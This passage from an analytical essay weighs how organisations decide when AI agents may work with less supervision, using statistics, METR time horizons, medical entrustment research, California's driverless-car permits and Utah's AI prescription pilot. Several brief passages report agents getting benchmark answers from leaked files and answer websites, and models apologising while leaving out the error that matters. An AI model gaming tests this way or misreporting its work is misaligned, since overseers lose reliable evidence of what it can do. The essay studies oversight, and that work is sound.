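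A single failure raises the number of trials required from about 3,000 to about 4,700. A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks is twice as reliable as the standard requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so the organisation would usually hold it back. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer but costs more to run.

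The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same task generally aren't. Suppose a team gives an agent 300 tasks and runs each one ten times. If the agent behaves like the steady one above, the last nine runs of each task add no information, so 3,000 clean runs count as only 300. The bound is then 1% rather than 0.1%. Running one task five times is a good way to measure consistency, but estimating the failure rate on new work requires many different tasks. The team also needs new evidence whenever it changes the model or the tools, because the old results came from a different agent.

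This limits the comparison with aviation. Rabanser and colleagues mention the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by trial alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, or 340,000 years of continuous flying. Regulators therefore need other evidence. Rabanser and colleagues note that regulators require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. AI agents don't meet that requirement. Their results varied between runs even when the researchers set the models' deliberate randomness to zero. An organisation can set minimum standards for agents as aviation does, but it can't yet support them with much of the same engineering evidence.

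### What a time horizon measures

None of these metrics measures how long a task an agent can handle, which matters when a team wants to move from small fixes to large changes. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the method. METR had about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that would take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. It paid skilled people to do many of them against the clock and estimated the times for the others. Each AI model then attempted each task several times, typically eight. METR fitted a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

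*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest figures. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

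### Why a 50% horizon is not a licence to work alone

A 27-hour horizon is remarkable, but by definition it means the model fails about half of the tasks of that length. Few employers would let a person with that record work unchecked. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as how long an agent can act autonomously. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can do, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

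A model's time horizon is much shorter at stricter success rates, and even 80% is a low standard for unsupervised work. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate and a little over one hour for 80%. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from early 2026.

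Nobody has published a reliable figure for the 99% horizon, but the formula can illustrate how short it might be. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, which come close to METR's two figures for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes, the 90% horizon is 18 minutes, and the 99% horizon is 20 seconds. The 99% figure is not a serious estimate, because it extrapolates the curve far beyond what the data can support. It does show that a long 50% horizon guarantees little about the task lengths at which an agent almost never fails.

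Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph built on 50% success does not address reliability, and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. Answering a similar question, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which are very similar. That is a reasonable guess about how fast the horizon grows, but a team deciding on autonomy needs to know how long it is now, because a 99% horizon could double every few months and still be only a few minutes.

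Even the published horizons are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR found that fitting equally reasonable curves could cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. In one check, it changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, because the occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. A promotion rule based on the 50% horizon would therefore have penalised the model for making fewer mistakes.

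More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We’re actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Autonomy as the hardest level passed

A proposal from March 2026 defines a system's autonomy as the hardest level of task at which its success rate exceeds a set threshold. A time horizon is much the same idea, but with a continuous scale instead of levels.

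This view is attractive because it makes autonomy measurable, so two organisations can compare their agents without arguing about impressions. But the level an agent gets depends heavily on the success rate they require. For example, an agent might succeed on 99%, 96%, 92%, 81% and 40% of tasks at five levels of rising difficulty. Its autonomy would be level 4 if the required rate were 80%, level 3 at 90% and level 2 at 95%. Each level also needs enough trials. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 90% of the time takes 29 trials without a failure, so two or three impressive successes at level 5 would prove very little.

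Tasks may not fit on a single scale of difficulty, either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents inside the company succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. An agent like this could pass a hard task of one kind and fail an easier task of another. The hardest level it passed would then overstate what it can do alone, unless the rule also required it to pass every easier level. A separate threshold for each kind of work would be safer.

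The definition also departs from the ordinary meaning of autonomy. People grant autonomy, and they can withhold it even from a system that passes every level. It would be more natural to treat the result as an upper limit on the autonomy a system may have.

### Someone still has to choose the number

Critics can fairly say that a threshold only moves human judgement earlier, because somebody has to choose the success rate, decide what counts as a failure and say how bad each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the way they choose and combine metrics is subjective. They also accept that more consistency isn't always better. A brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time.

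The choice need not be arbitrary, however. Suppose that checking one piece of an agent's work costs *R*, that an uncaught failure costs *H*, and that a reviewer would catch every failure. Dropping the review saves *R* per task and adds an expected loss of *f* × *H*, so it pays when

*f* < *R* / *H*.

If, hypothetically, a review costs $20 and a failure costs $2,000, the agent may work alone once its failure rate is below 1%, which takes about 300 trials without a failure to show. If a failure costs $20,000, the limit falls to 0.1% and showing it takes about 3,000 such trials. These figures illustrate the Princeton argument that the required reliability rises with the damage an unchecked mistake can do. If the reviewer would catch only half of the failures, the permitted failure rate doubles because each review prevents less damage on average.

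People must still supply *H*, which is often the hardest part. A company can estimate what a wrong refund costs, but it may have little idea what leaking a customer's medical history would cost. An advantage of the calculation over deciding case by case is that the company has to make this judgement openly and before it sees how well its favourite agent did. But the calculation also creates a target, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve the scores without fixing the failures behind them.

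### Whether the trials resemble the work

All of these numbers, including the 3/*n* bound, apply only if future tasks are like the ones in the trials. Three thousand refunds processed without error are almost no evidence of how an agent will do the first time it tries to rebook a cancelled flight.

Test tasks differ from real work in fairly predictable ways, and Witkin quotes METR's own list of them in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, which favours problems with clear answers. None of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes heavily. A task in which an agent can't do serious damage is a poor test of one that will control a production database. Code that passes automatic tests can also fail a human review. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether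 AI will soon replace workers. That seems too strong, because the benchmark tracks large changes in what models can do, but the differences matter a lot to someone deciding whether to stop checking a system's work.

Agents succeed much less often inside AI companies than the benchmark suggests. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from general capability scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

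The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because METR timed outsiders who were new to each problem, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would still leave OpenAI's agents at about a third of the extrapolated length. The company's own figures are a better guide for granting autonomy, since they come from the work the agents would be doing.

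Tests can also mislead because of errors in their construction. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA setup, they found three ways for an agent to reach the answers. One file contained both the question and its solution, a folder name revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers closed all three. In τ-bench, errors lowered scores instead. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those, accuracy rose for every model, and the models also looked better calibrated, because a faulty answer key no longer marked their confident, correct answers as wrong. An organisation that relied on the uncorrected tests could have given more autonomy to an agent that had looked up the answers, or withheld it from one that had answered correctly.

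The best trials use the organisation's own work. A team can have an agent propose decisions without carrying them out, then compare them with its staff's decisions. At 200 decisions a week, collecting 3,000 would take 15 weeks. Such trials avoid most of the artificiality of benchmarks, but they cover only the work the team already gives the agent, and somebody has to judge whether each decision was right.

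## The view that people should decide

Even a trial on an organisation's own work needs people to judge the results. Supporters of human assessment would also let people who have examined or worked with the system decide whether it is ready for harder tasks. These assessors may consider success rates and time horizons, but they would use their own judgement rather than a formula.

Supporters of this view argue that people can notice a fault nobody thought to measure, and can ask a different question when the task changes. People can also weigh what a failure would do to a particular patient or customer, and others can hold them responsible for a wrong decision.

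### Faults that nobody listed

A metric covers only the faults its designers thought of. Suppose an airline counts its AI agent's wrong refunds and broken rules, and both counts are close to zero. An employee who reads the agent's messages may still notice that it discourages customers from appealing, which nobody had thought to measure. Similarly, in 2025 some of OpenAI's testers felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off, despite good test results.

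Tests can also have faults. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a small language model by a team at the Chinese institute Zhongguancun Academy, describes a benchmark of 2,503 short questions that takes two to three minutes to run. AI models helped write the questions and the scoring programs, and repeated checks then exposed ambiguous questions and scoring errors. The team found that models couldn't be left to fix these alone, because they could repeat earlier assumptions or miss errors that were related to one another. Human experts had to settle disagreements, look for patterns in the failures and approve the changes. This is one team's account of its own work, but it counts against letting scores alone decide, because people still have to check that the scores are meaningful.

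However, people can only notice problems in the tasks they review. If an agent does something terrible in one task out of 1,000, a person who reads 100 of its tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Human assessors are most useful for finding fairly common faults that nobody has thought to count.

### A person choosing the difficulty

A person who can watch the learner has more information than someone guessing from how a task looks. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, tested this with three simulated agents. One crossed a grid with up to five obstacles, and another, a four-limbed crawler, had to reach a target on the ground. In the third task, Wall-Jumper, the agent had to get past a wall to reach a mat. It could jump a low wall directly but needed a box to get over walls higher than about 6.5 (the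 maximum was 8).

At each tenth of the training run, a user inspected the agent's progress and made the task easier, made it harder or left it alone. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues also trained a Wall-Jumper agent on an automatic schedule that raised the wall at fixed intervals. The walls stayed easy for the first 3 million of 5 million steps. The agent soon mastered them, and because each extra step brought a small penalty, it had no incentive to use the box. When the walls became too high to jump, it failed to adapt and its performance dropped.

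Zeng and colleagues report two user-guided runs of Wall-Jumper, and both did much better than the automatic schedule. One also clearly beat an agent trained without a curriculum, while the other only matched that agent.

This result doesn't show that people do better than a good metric. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they had few users, and the difference between the two runs suggests that the choice of user matters a good deal. The automatic schedule was also a weak comparison, because it raised the difficulty regardless of how the agent was doing. OpenAI's threshold rule for its robot hand adjusts difficulty based on success, so it would probably have moved the agent past the easy walls much sooner.

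It is less clear what a threshold rule would do once the agent needed the box. The success rate might collapse, and the rule would then lower the wall until the agent could jump over it, only to raise it again. A person who saw the agent running at the wall and ignoring the box would understand the problem at once. Zeng and colleagues concede that detailed enough rules could handle their task, but they think people are needed because real situations can be too complicated for anyone to write all the rules in advance.

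On the grid, user-guided agents handled five obstacles, while agents without a curriculum failed with more than three. User-guided crawlers also moved faster and reached more distant targets. These comparisons are weak evidence about who should choose the difficulty, because an automatic curriculum might have done as well, as one roughly did in Matiisen and colleagues' Minecraft mazes.

In Wall-Jumper, the agent trained without a curriculum showed an unlisted fault. It used the box even when the wall was low enough to jump. Anyone watching would see the mistake immediately, but the agent still reached the mat, so its success rate would look fine. At a penalty of 0.0005 per step, 100 wasted steps would lower its reward by only 0.05.

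### How doctors decide that a trainee may act alone

Hospitals similarly have to decide when a trainee is ready for more responsibility. Many medical schools now organise this decision around entrustable professional activities, units of clinical work, such as a lumbar puncture in a child, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is competent enough. The supervisor judges how much supervision the trainee needs for that activity rather than giving a general mark for skill. *Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate, 2016) describes a five-level scale on which a trainee at level 1 may only watch, one at level 3 may act with a supervisor available but not directly overseeing the work, and one at level 5 may supervise juniors.

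Supervisors make some of these decisions on the spot, and the decision can depend on the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student who is about to question a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might let the student do it alone and judge the result from the student's report. If the patient were a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain, the supervisor might want to be in the room, because a missed symptom could be much more serious even though the student's ability is the same.

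Other decisions are lasting, such as the formal decision ten Cate describes, which permits a trainee to do an activity unsupervised from then on and obliges them to do it when patients need it. He recommends basing such decisions on several sources, including short observations, tests, and feedback from different colleagues.

*The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) combined the findings of ten studies of why clinicians trust trainees. Capability came up most often, but supervisors also wanted trainees to be honest about mistakes, keep their promises, and prepare for possible problems. Many of the studies stressed humility, by which ten Cate and Chen mean knowing one's limits and asking for help. One clinician trusted a trainee because he came and asked when he didn't know something.

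These qualities matter because a supervisor who leaves the room has to predict what the trainee will do in situations that neither of them has seen. A trainee who is slightly less skilled but calls for help in time may be safer than a more skilled one who doesn't. Ten Cate and Chen therefore recommend an overall judgement with these qualities in mind and warn that rating forms would lose much of the detail.

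The synthesis by ten Cate and Chen shows which qualities supervisors value, but not whether those qualities predict safe work. They chose the ten studies for their influence on the field, and six relied on interviews. Supervisors also judged trainees partly by reputation and apparent confidence, which are much weaker grounds for trust.

Some medical educators want to apply the same approach to AI. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues that a chatbot might be suitable for low-stakes practice in taking a patient's history but unsafe as the only source of feedback on a student's professional communication. A model can pass examination questions and still fail when it has to apply a hospital's local protocols. *AI-PACE* describes a proposal by Gin and colleagues to judge AI tools on ability, integrity and benevolence, as supervisors judge trainees.

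However, an AI system may not show these qualities in the way a person does. If a trainee has admitted several mistakes, a supervisor can reasonably expect more honesty in future. A model may apologise readily because its training rewarded apologies, and still fail to mention the error that matters, so assessors would need to compare what it reported with what it did. Asking for help is easier to observe. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although it may not be asking at the right moments.

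### How far supervisors agree

A single supervisor's opinion is fairly unreliable. Lister, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship*, studied 10,034 ratings of 398 medical students at the University of Minnesota. They estimated that five ratings, each by a different assessor, would give a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in ratings would come from real differences between students rather than from differences between assessors or occasions.

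A standard formula shows what this implies for one rating. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent ratings has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Setting *R* to 0.80 and *k* to 5 gives *r* ≈ 0.44, so less than half of the variation in single ratings would reflect differences between the students. Three ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.71 and ten to about 0.89. An AI team that asks one developer whether an agent is ready would be wise to ask several more developers and have them review different pieces of work.

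Minnesota may be unusually good at this because its assessors are specially trained. Its estimate also comes from only 72 students and a single activity, taking a history and examining the patient. Lister and colleagues cite a study across several medical schools in which the number of ratings needed ranged from 3 to more than 560. In anaesthesia, *There is no “too small” for frequent workplace-based assessment* puts the number at 12 ratings by four supervisors, covering three activities.

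Trainees and supervisors also rate the same work differently. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, their scores on a nine-point scale matched exactly 32% of the time and were within one point 66% of the time. Trainees usually rated themselves lower, with an average of 6.1 compared with the supervisors' 6.8.

Some disagreement between supervisors is harmless, because one may have seen a trainee handle an emergency that another missed. But supervisors also differ in temperament. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* describes a range from micromanagers, who hand over very little, to minimalists, who allow almost total autonomy. Micromanagers' trainees are poorly prepared for independent work, and minimalists' trainees can end up with more responsibility than is safe. An AI agent's autonomy could similarly depend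 on which manager happened to be in charge of it.

It can help if the form asks what happened. Minnesota has supervisors record this on a scale from the student only watching to the supervisor double-checking the key parts of the student's work. A coding team could similarly record how much of each fix the developer had to change. That would reveal when a developer quietly corrects one fix in fifteen, which a simple question about readiness could miss.

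### Someone to hold responsible

A supervisor answers for the care that a trainee gives. According to *Entrustable professional activities for workplace assessment of general practice trainees*, this makes the supervisor vulnerable, because the trainee's mistake becomes the supervisor's problem too. Supporters of human assessment see this as an advantage. A person who will have to explain a decision has a reason to look carefully before making it, and an injured patient can demand an explanation from a person but not from a success rate.

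This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but a weaker one for letting that person decide without a rule. A hospital could hold a manager responsible for choosing a threshold and checking that it worked. Responsibility also means little if the person had no real chance to spot a problem, as when a reviewer has to approve hundreds of changes a day.

Fear of blame can also make people too cautious. Suppose promoting a system too early would do an organisation twice as much harm as promoting it too late. By the earlier formula, the organisation should promote the system once it is more than 67% confident that the system is ready. If the manager expects five times as much blame for an accident as for an equally harmful delay, the same formula gives the manager a threshold of 91%. The organisation can reduce this bias by asking managers to justify delays as well as promotions.

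### How users hand over control

Users of coding agents already decide how much to supervise. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as newcomers, and also interrupt the agent more. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 5%, they had changed the requirements partway through, which a test written beforehand could hardly have covered.

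Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making the work safer. It prefers to make sure people can see what an agent is doing and step in. On this view, people keep assessing the system after it moves to harder tasks, and the user can take back control at any time.

The figures describe what users do, which may not be what they should do. Some of the increase may come from people changing a default setting they found annoying. People who distrusted the agent may also have quit before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review. In law or medicine, checking the work can take as much expertise as doing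 it.

Anthropic found that among agents customers had built on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This may be harmless, since long tasks have too many steps to approve one by one and may come from more experienced users. But if people were matching supervision to difficulty, they would probably be more involved in complex tasks.

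### One team's ratings of its own agents

The ZGCM-1 team used AI agents throughout the development of its model and then assessed how much the agents could do alone. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of work from L1 to L5. At L3, the agent manages routine work, but a person approves important decisions. At L4, the agent plans and carries out the work alone, within goals and limits that people set.

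The team, which had worked with these agents, then agreed on a level of autonomy for each kind of work rather than a single level for the whole project. It put two kinds at L4 (running and monitoring experiments, and deploying models), two at L2 (designing model architectures and designing learning algorithms), and the other seven at L3.

The agreed levels were more cautious than the individual ratings. Seven of the nine contributors put model evaluation at L4, one put it at L3 and one at L1, and the team settled on L3. For three other kinds of work, six of the nine chose L4 and the team again chose L3. The team never chose a level above the median rating. Using the median would have put six kinds of work at L4 instead of two.

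Discussion may have improved the result. The contributor who gave model evaluation an L1 might have seen a serious failure that the others had missed, and a median would not reflect that. The team's trouble with its own benchmark also makes caution about evaluation seem sensible. But the lower levels could equally reflect general caution or the influence of one persuasive colleague. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they record how independently the agents work, and *ZGCM-1* states that more autonomy doesn't imply better results. The raters were also judging a way of working that their own team had built.

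### Cost and speed

Careful human assessment takes a lot of time, mostly because supervisors have to watch someone work for long enough to form an opinion. Five ratings for each of Minnesota's 13 activities would mean 65 per student, but the average student received 25 during the eight-week placement. In *Mobile-based Assessment of Entrustable Professional Activities in Urology Training*, supervisors took a median of only 16 seconds to fill in the form.

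The cost is easier to justify for AI because many people can use the same system, whereas a hospital has to assess each trainee separately. If a thorough review of an agent cost $50,000 and 1,000 teams used that agent for the same kind of work, the review would cost $50 per team. The saving is smaller when the teams' work differs, and much of the review has to be repeated when the developer releases a new model.

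Speed is a more serious objection in training, where a rule may adjust the difficulty thousands of times. No one could approve every small change to the simulated worlds in which OpenAI's robot hand practised. But a person could make a few large changes without watching everything, and leave the small ones to software. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the user intervened ten times while the crawler took 10 million steps in about three hours.

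### Trust that grows with familiarity

People may also come to trust a system simply because they have used it for a long time. Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, offer some evidence of this from medicine. They studied 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants in neurological intensive care at five American hospitals. Physicians rated how much supervision each one needed. The participants then handled two simulated emergencies, and raters scored them on a checklist of 43 actions.

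The physicians' ratings correlated at 0.57 with the checklist scores and 0.85 with months of experience, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Physicians may partly give credit for time on the job, or experience may improve clinicians in ways that two short simulations don't capture. The 0.57 may also overstate the agreement between ratings and checklist scores, because the people who scored the simulations had also supplied supervision ratings.

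For 17 of the participants, Harrison and colleagues also had ratings from supervisors who were themselves nurse practitioners or physician assistants. These ratings barely correlated with simulated performance (−0.02) or experience (0.04). The figures are imprecise because the sample is so small, but they are a reason not to assume that anyone who has worked closely with a trainee can judge whether that trainee is ready.

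Claude Code's users interrupt it more as they gain experience, so they don't seem to have merely become complacent. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows how many mistakes they let through.

An organisation can guard against familiarity by giving the decision to people whose judgment doesn't depend on a single working relationship. At Minnesota, trained committees decide whether to entrust a student with an activity, using ratings from all the required placements. Good ratings from one placement are never enough. A software company could ask a developer from another team to read a sample of the agent's work before reducing supervision. Independent review matters most when a new model replaces the old one, because users may transfer trust built over months to a system they have never seen work.

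## The view that fixed conditions and human approval should both be required

A written threshold can't cover faults that nobody thought of, and a person who has used a system for months may be too ready to trust it. Some regulators and companies therefore want both safeguards. They write down conditions before the results come in, and once a system meets them, a named person or official body must still approve moving it to harder tasks.

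Fixed conditions stop people from lowering the standard. Suppose a company decides that an agent needs a 95% success rate to work unsupervised, and after three months it reaches 93%. Customers are waiting and a rival has already launched. If nobody had written the number down, 93% would probably start to look good enough. If the agent instead reaches 96% but somebody has noticed that it hides its mistakes, a human approver can still refuse.

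Human approval adds more when the approver looks at evidence that the fixed conditions don't use. Suppose 20% of unready systems would meet the conditions, and the approver would wrongly accept 30% of unready systems. If those errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of unready systems pass both checks. If the approver only rereads the scores used in the conditions, the figure stays close to 20%.

Requiring both also holds back more systems that are ready. If 90% of them pass each step, about 81% pass both. The combination therefore suits work in which promoting a system too early does much more harm than promoting it too late, such as driving or prescribing drugs.

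### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it can apply to offer a service to the public. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a minimum distance for each testing stage of 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

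The manufacturer must also describe its safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The safety case must cover cybersecurity, the AI and how the company runs its fleet. It may also explain how the company's testing deals with dangerous situations its engineers have not yet identified.

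California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires both the manufacturer and the DMV to approve a launch. The manufacturer certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads, and someone signs its reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV makes its own decision and may consult outside experts. It can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk, even when the manufacturer has driven all the required miles.

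That power to refuse matters because meeting the mileage minimum shows very little by itself. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash only rules out crash rates above about one in 16,700 miles. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year and crashed that often would have an accident about every 17 months. The deployment rules require applicants to report their collisions and hard braking, but no fixed number of either disqualifies them. The minimum ensures that the DMV has some evidence, and its officials have to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

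A permit covers only the conditions that the DMV approved. A manufacturer must apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For a light vehicle, the new application requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 miles of testing. This is a sensible requirement for promotion, because a good record on city streets in daylight is weak evidence about driving on freeways at night. But an ordinary software update is not on the list, although it can change how every car in the fleet drives. The company's own decision to release such an update is usually the only approval.

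### How Waymo lost its access to freeways

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already had its permit when the new rules arrived. In November 2025 the DMV extended the permit to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo began driving on California's freeways the same month.

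In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled about 3,800 vehicles. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and expanded its California service area in August.

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" and Waymo's reply that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

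Waymo's overall safety figures were very good at the time. Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A newspaper analysis of federal data, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

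### What the average missed

An average over all of a company's driving can hide a serious problem in a rare situation. Suppose, using invented figures, that one mile in 1,000 passes through an active construction zone, and that human drivers are equally safe everywhere. If a robotaxi is 50 times as dangerous as a person in those zones and 87% safer everywhere else, its injury rate relative to a human driver's is

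0.999 × 0.13 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.18.

This robotaxi would also have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars are nearly that dangerous around construction, but the headline figure can't rule it out.

Crash statistics also leave out near misses. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone adds a few safe miles to the record. Under the DMV's definition, a hazard is imminent if a severe injury is substantially likely should the cars keep running until an investigation is complete, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

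The three cars on Route 101 also show how a fleet of robotaxis differs from a group of human drivers. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread a lane closure in the same way, like the coding models that repeated one misunderstanding on every run, whereas one person's confusion is little evidence that the next driver will be confused. A fault that looks rare per mile can therefore put several cars among the same road workers within minutes.

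This doesn't prove that the ban made people safer overall. If Waymo's cars are still safer than human drivers on freeways, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis face more risk. The published average doesn't show whether they are, because it combines freeways and city streets. The DMV limited the possible harm by banning only freeway driving, where the problem had occurred, so Waymo's rides on city streets continued.

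### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is trying a similar staged approach in medicine. An AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. It covers 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks for a newer prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

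Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) repeated a report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before full automation. The agreement that the state and the company signed in October 2025 has a weaker rule. As Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out, it has three phases:

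1. For the first 250 patients in total, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The difference is large because the agreement covers at least nine classes of drugs, including heart medicines and antidepressants. The reported rule would therefore have required at least 2,250 reviews before any class was fully automated.

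### What 250 patients can show

If physicians found no serious error among the first 250 patients, the state could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below about 1.2%. That is a weak guarantee for a service that might eventually handle many thousands of renewals. An error that seriously endangers one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 250 patients and a 29% chance of not appearing among the first 1,250.

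There is much less evidence about any particular drug. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and a record with no serious errors would rule out only serious error rates above roughly 10%. With 192 drugs, there would be little more than one patient per drug. The reported rule would have given each class the 1.2% bound, which is a good argument for it. But even that rule would group together drugs with quite different dangers. The agreement's list includes both blood thinners and vitamin supplements.

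The third phase is better at finding common problems than rare ones. Suppose the system handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes two serious errors. Reviewing a random 5% gives about a 10% chance of catching at least one error that month, and reviewing 10% gives a 19% chance. Reviewing 5% for a year raises the chance to about 71%, but by then 24 patients have received a dangerous renewal. Concentrating the reviews on the riskiest drugs would probably work better than sampling purely at random.

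### Results so far

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious the rest. Across both groups, physicians agreed with the system's decision in about 85% of cases.

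The 9% matters most for promotion. If the second phase had the same results, about 65 of its 1,000 patients would receive a renewal before a physician had seen the case and asked for more information. These renewals would not necessarily be dangerous errors. An early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that the company rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

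These figures warrant caution because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out, though the state has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, a physician could agree with its recommendation without knowing that anything was missing.

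Utah considered requiring access to the patient's existing health record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The record would give the reviewer some evidence that didn't come from the system under review.

### Who decides on the next phase

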